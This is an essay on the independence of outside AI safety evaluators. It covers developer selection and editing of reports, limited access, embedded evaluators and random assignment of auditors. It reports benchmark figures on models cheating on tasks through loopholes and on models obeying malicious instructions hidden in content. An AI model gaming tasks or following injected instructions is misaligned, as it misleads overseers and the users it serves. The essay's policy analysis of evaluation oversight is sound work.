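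A zero means that a report omitted the subject, and it isn't evidence of a conflict of interest. Some reporting has since improved. METR's 2026 reports state whether METR was paid, how long it had access and who could edit the text. Official rules may have done little to encourage this. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosures about integrity and two for disclosures about access and resources.

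The checklist can be applied to arrangements that are already public: METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and an order from the SI Force, the White House body for superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the order gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

| Form of dependence | A documented arrangement | What an audit card would add |
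|---|---|---|
| Selection | Frontier developers must hire their own safety auditors | How the developer found and chose them, and whether it approached others |
| Payment | METR took no payment for testing Claude Opus 5.5 | Earlier payments, financial interests and any bonus tied to results |
| Access and time | METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 | Documents withheld, safeguards removed, computing power, staff, and whether the time was enough |
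| Editing and publication | Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had to approve METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol | Confidentiality terms, who reviewed the text and what they removed |

### How selection and editing change a result

If a developer can quietly consult several evaluators and publish only the favourable results, a clearance becomes weaker evidence of safety, even if every evaluator is honest. Staufer and colleagues call this "opinion shopping". Suppose an evaluator clears 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so that a clearance has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. A developer that consults three such evaluators with independent errors will get at least one clearance for 99.9% of safe models and 66% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio of a published clearance then falls to 1.5.

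A developer's right to edit reports can do as much harm even with only one evaluator. If the edits make half of all unfavourable reports look favourable, 95% of safe models and 65% of unsafe ones will appear to pass, again a ratio of about 1.5. Removing security details needn't have this effect, so a report should describe what kind of material the developer removed.

If a developer has one evaluator and suppresses every unfavourable report entirely, a published clearance still has a ratio of 3, because blocking can't turn a bad report into a good one. Suppression misleads the people who see no report. They could treat the silence as evidence against safety at seven to one (70% against 10%), but only if they knew that the evaluation had taken place. An evaluator could therefore limit the damage by announcing each evaluation before it starts, if the contract allows it.

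Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues pointed out that developers grant this access voluntarily, so an evaluator that displeases a developer may not get in next time. There is some reassurance in the fact that Anthropic gave METR access for an 11-week study after METR had publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report. But this is only one organisation's record, and other evaluators may leave things out to protect their access.

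Limited access also makes an evaluation that finds no serious problems weaker evidence of safety. Ten days of testing without a serious finding is weaker evidence than ten weeks, and testers who only see a model with its production safeguards on may never learn what it does without them. Interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that commercial pressure to release a model often conflicts with the time evaluators need. If a report gives the start and end dates of testing and the version tested at each stage, readers can at least discount the result accordingly.

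### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding evaluators in a company could give them more time and more access to internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since started, but its critics aren't sure how much access it has granted. The blogger Zvi called its evaluators "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*, and said in *AI #197* that the company allowed "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

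An evaluator embedded at a company may still be unable to choose what to examine or to publish without permission. METR worked with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The additional access made METR's conclusions better founded but not much easier for anyone else to verify.

Working inside a company for months may also make evaluators more sympathetic to it. Rotating them would help, but each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. As with shorter evaluations, readers would need to know who chose the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what happens when they disagree with the company.

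### A tracker that ranks its partner's models

Testers who use publicly available models need much less from developers. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks for problems including cheating on tasks, manipulative design, excessive use of text and ideological bias. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan funds these public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

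| Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task by exploiting a loophole | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Following malicious instructions hidden in content, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

The large gaps are more reliable than the small ones because the cheating test has only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in just one scenario would have a cheating rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between Astra and the two Claude models, but not for the difference between Astra and Grok.

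The reported success rate also depends on the number of attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, a 94.3% success rate within 15 attacks would mean about 17% for a single attack. That estimate is only a rough guide, because real attacks on one model aren't independent. A developer that reported only the single-attack figure could make the same model look far safer.

A single grade per company would also hide differences between that company's models. Two of Google's models did best against hidden instructions, while another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in well over half of the runs.

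Gray Swan ranks Nvidia's models and is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. One Nvidia model ranked last at resisting hidden instructions, and other open models from Nvidia were among the worst at cheating, so the partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia good scores. The greater risk is in the choice of future tests. If any of the joint benchmarks enter the tracker, Nvidia will have helped design a test of its own models and will have known about it before its competitors.

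Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI, because its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. An audit card should list such a relationship next to the results, although OpenAI's first place for cheating is not evidence of favouritism and Google came first on the other test. An evaluator with independent funding for one project may still do other business with the companies it tests, so the checklist includes a question about earlier payments.

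### Auditors whom the polluter doesn't choose

Under the White House deadline, developers are to hire their own auditors, so the company under examination makes at least the first choice of auditor. Factories in Gujarat, India, also used to choose and pay their environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested an alternative.

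Researchers changed the audit system in several ways at once for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The remaining factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. An evaluator would look for the same pattern in AI results near a danger threshold. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

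Combining penalties with random assignment of auditors allows the penalties to be much smaller. Suppose an AI auditor can win a $1 million follow-up contract by softening a report, someone rechecks one report in five, and a recheck exposes the softening half the time. The auditor gets caught in 10% of cases, so the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh the expected gain. If a central body assigned the next contract at random, softening the report wouldn't help the auditor win it, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

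The Gujarat system would be harder to copy for AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with standard equipment, whereas rechecking an AI evaluation requires access to the same model version, the same harness and scarce expertise. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and if the pool is small, an evaluator might be assigned a model it can't test properly. A regulator could begin with rechecks alone and have a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests.

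Current US policy leaves most of these points open. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an outside auditor. According to Hashim and colleagues, three bills before Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before any release of an advanced model.

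A regulator with those powers could assign evaluators, collect their fees from developers and guarantee the evaluators access. It could also accept reports from auditors whom the developers had chosen and paid, but it would then be deciding whether to block a model based on evidence that the developer had helped to shape. The European Union faced part of the same choice when it drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Staufer and colleagues found that the third draft, from March 2025, appeared to require checks for conflicts of interest among external evaluators, but didn't require developers to describe those conflicts in the reports they submit.
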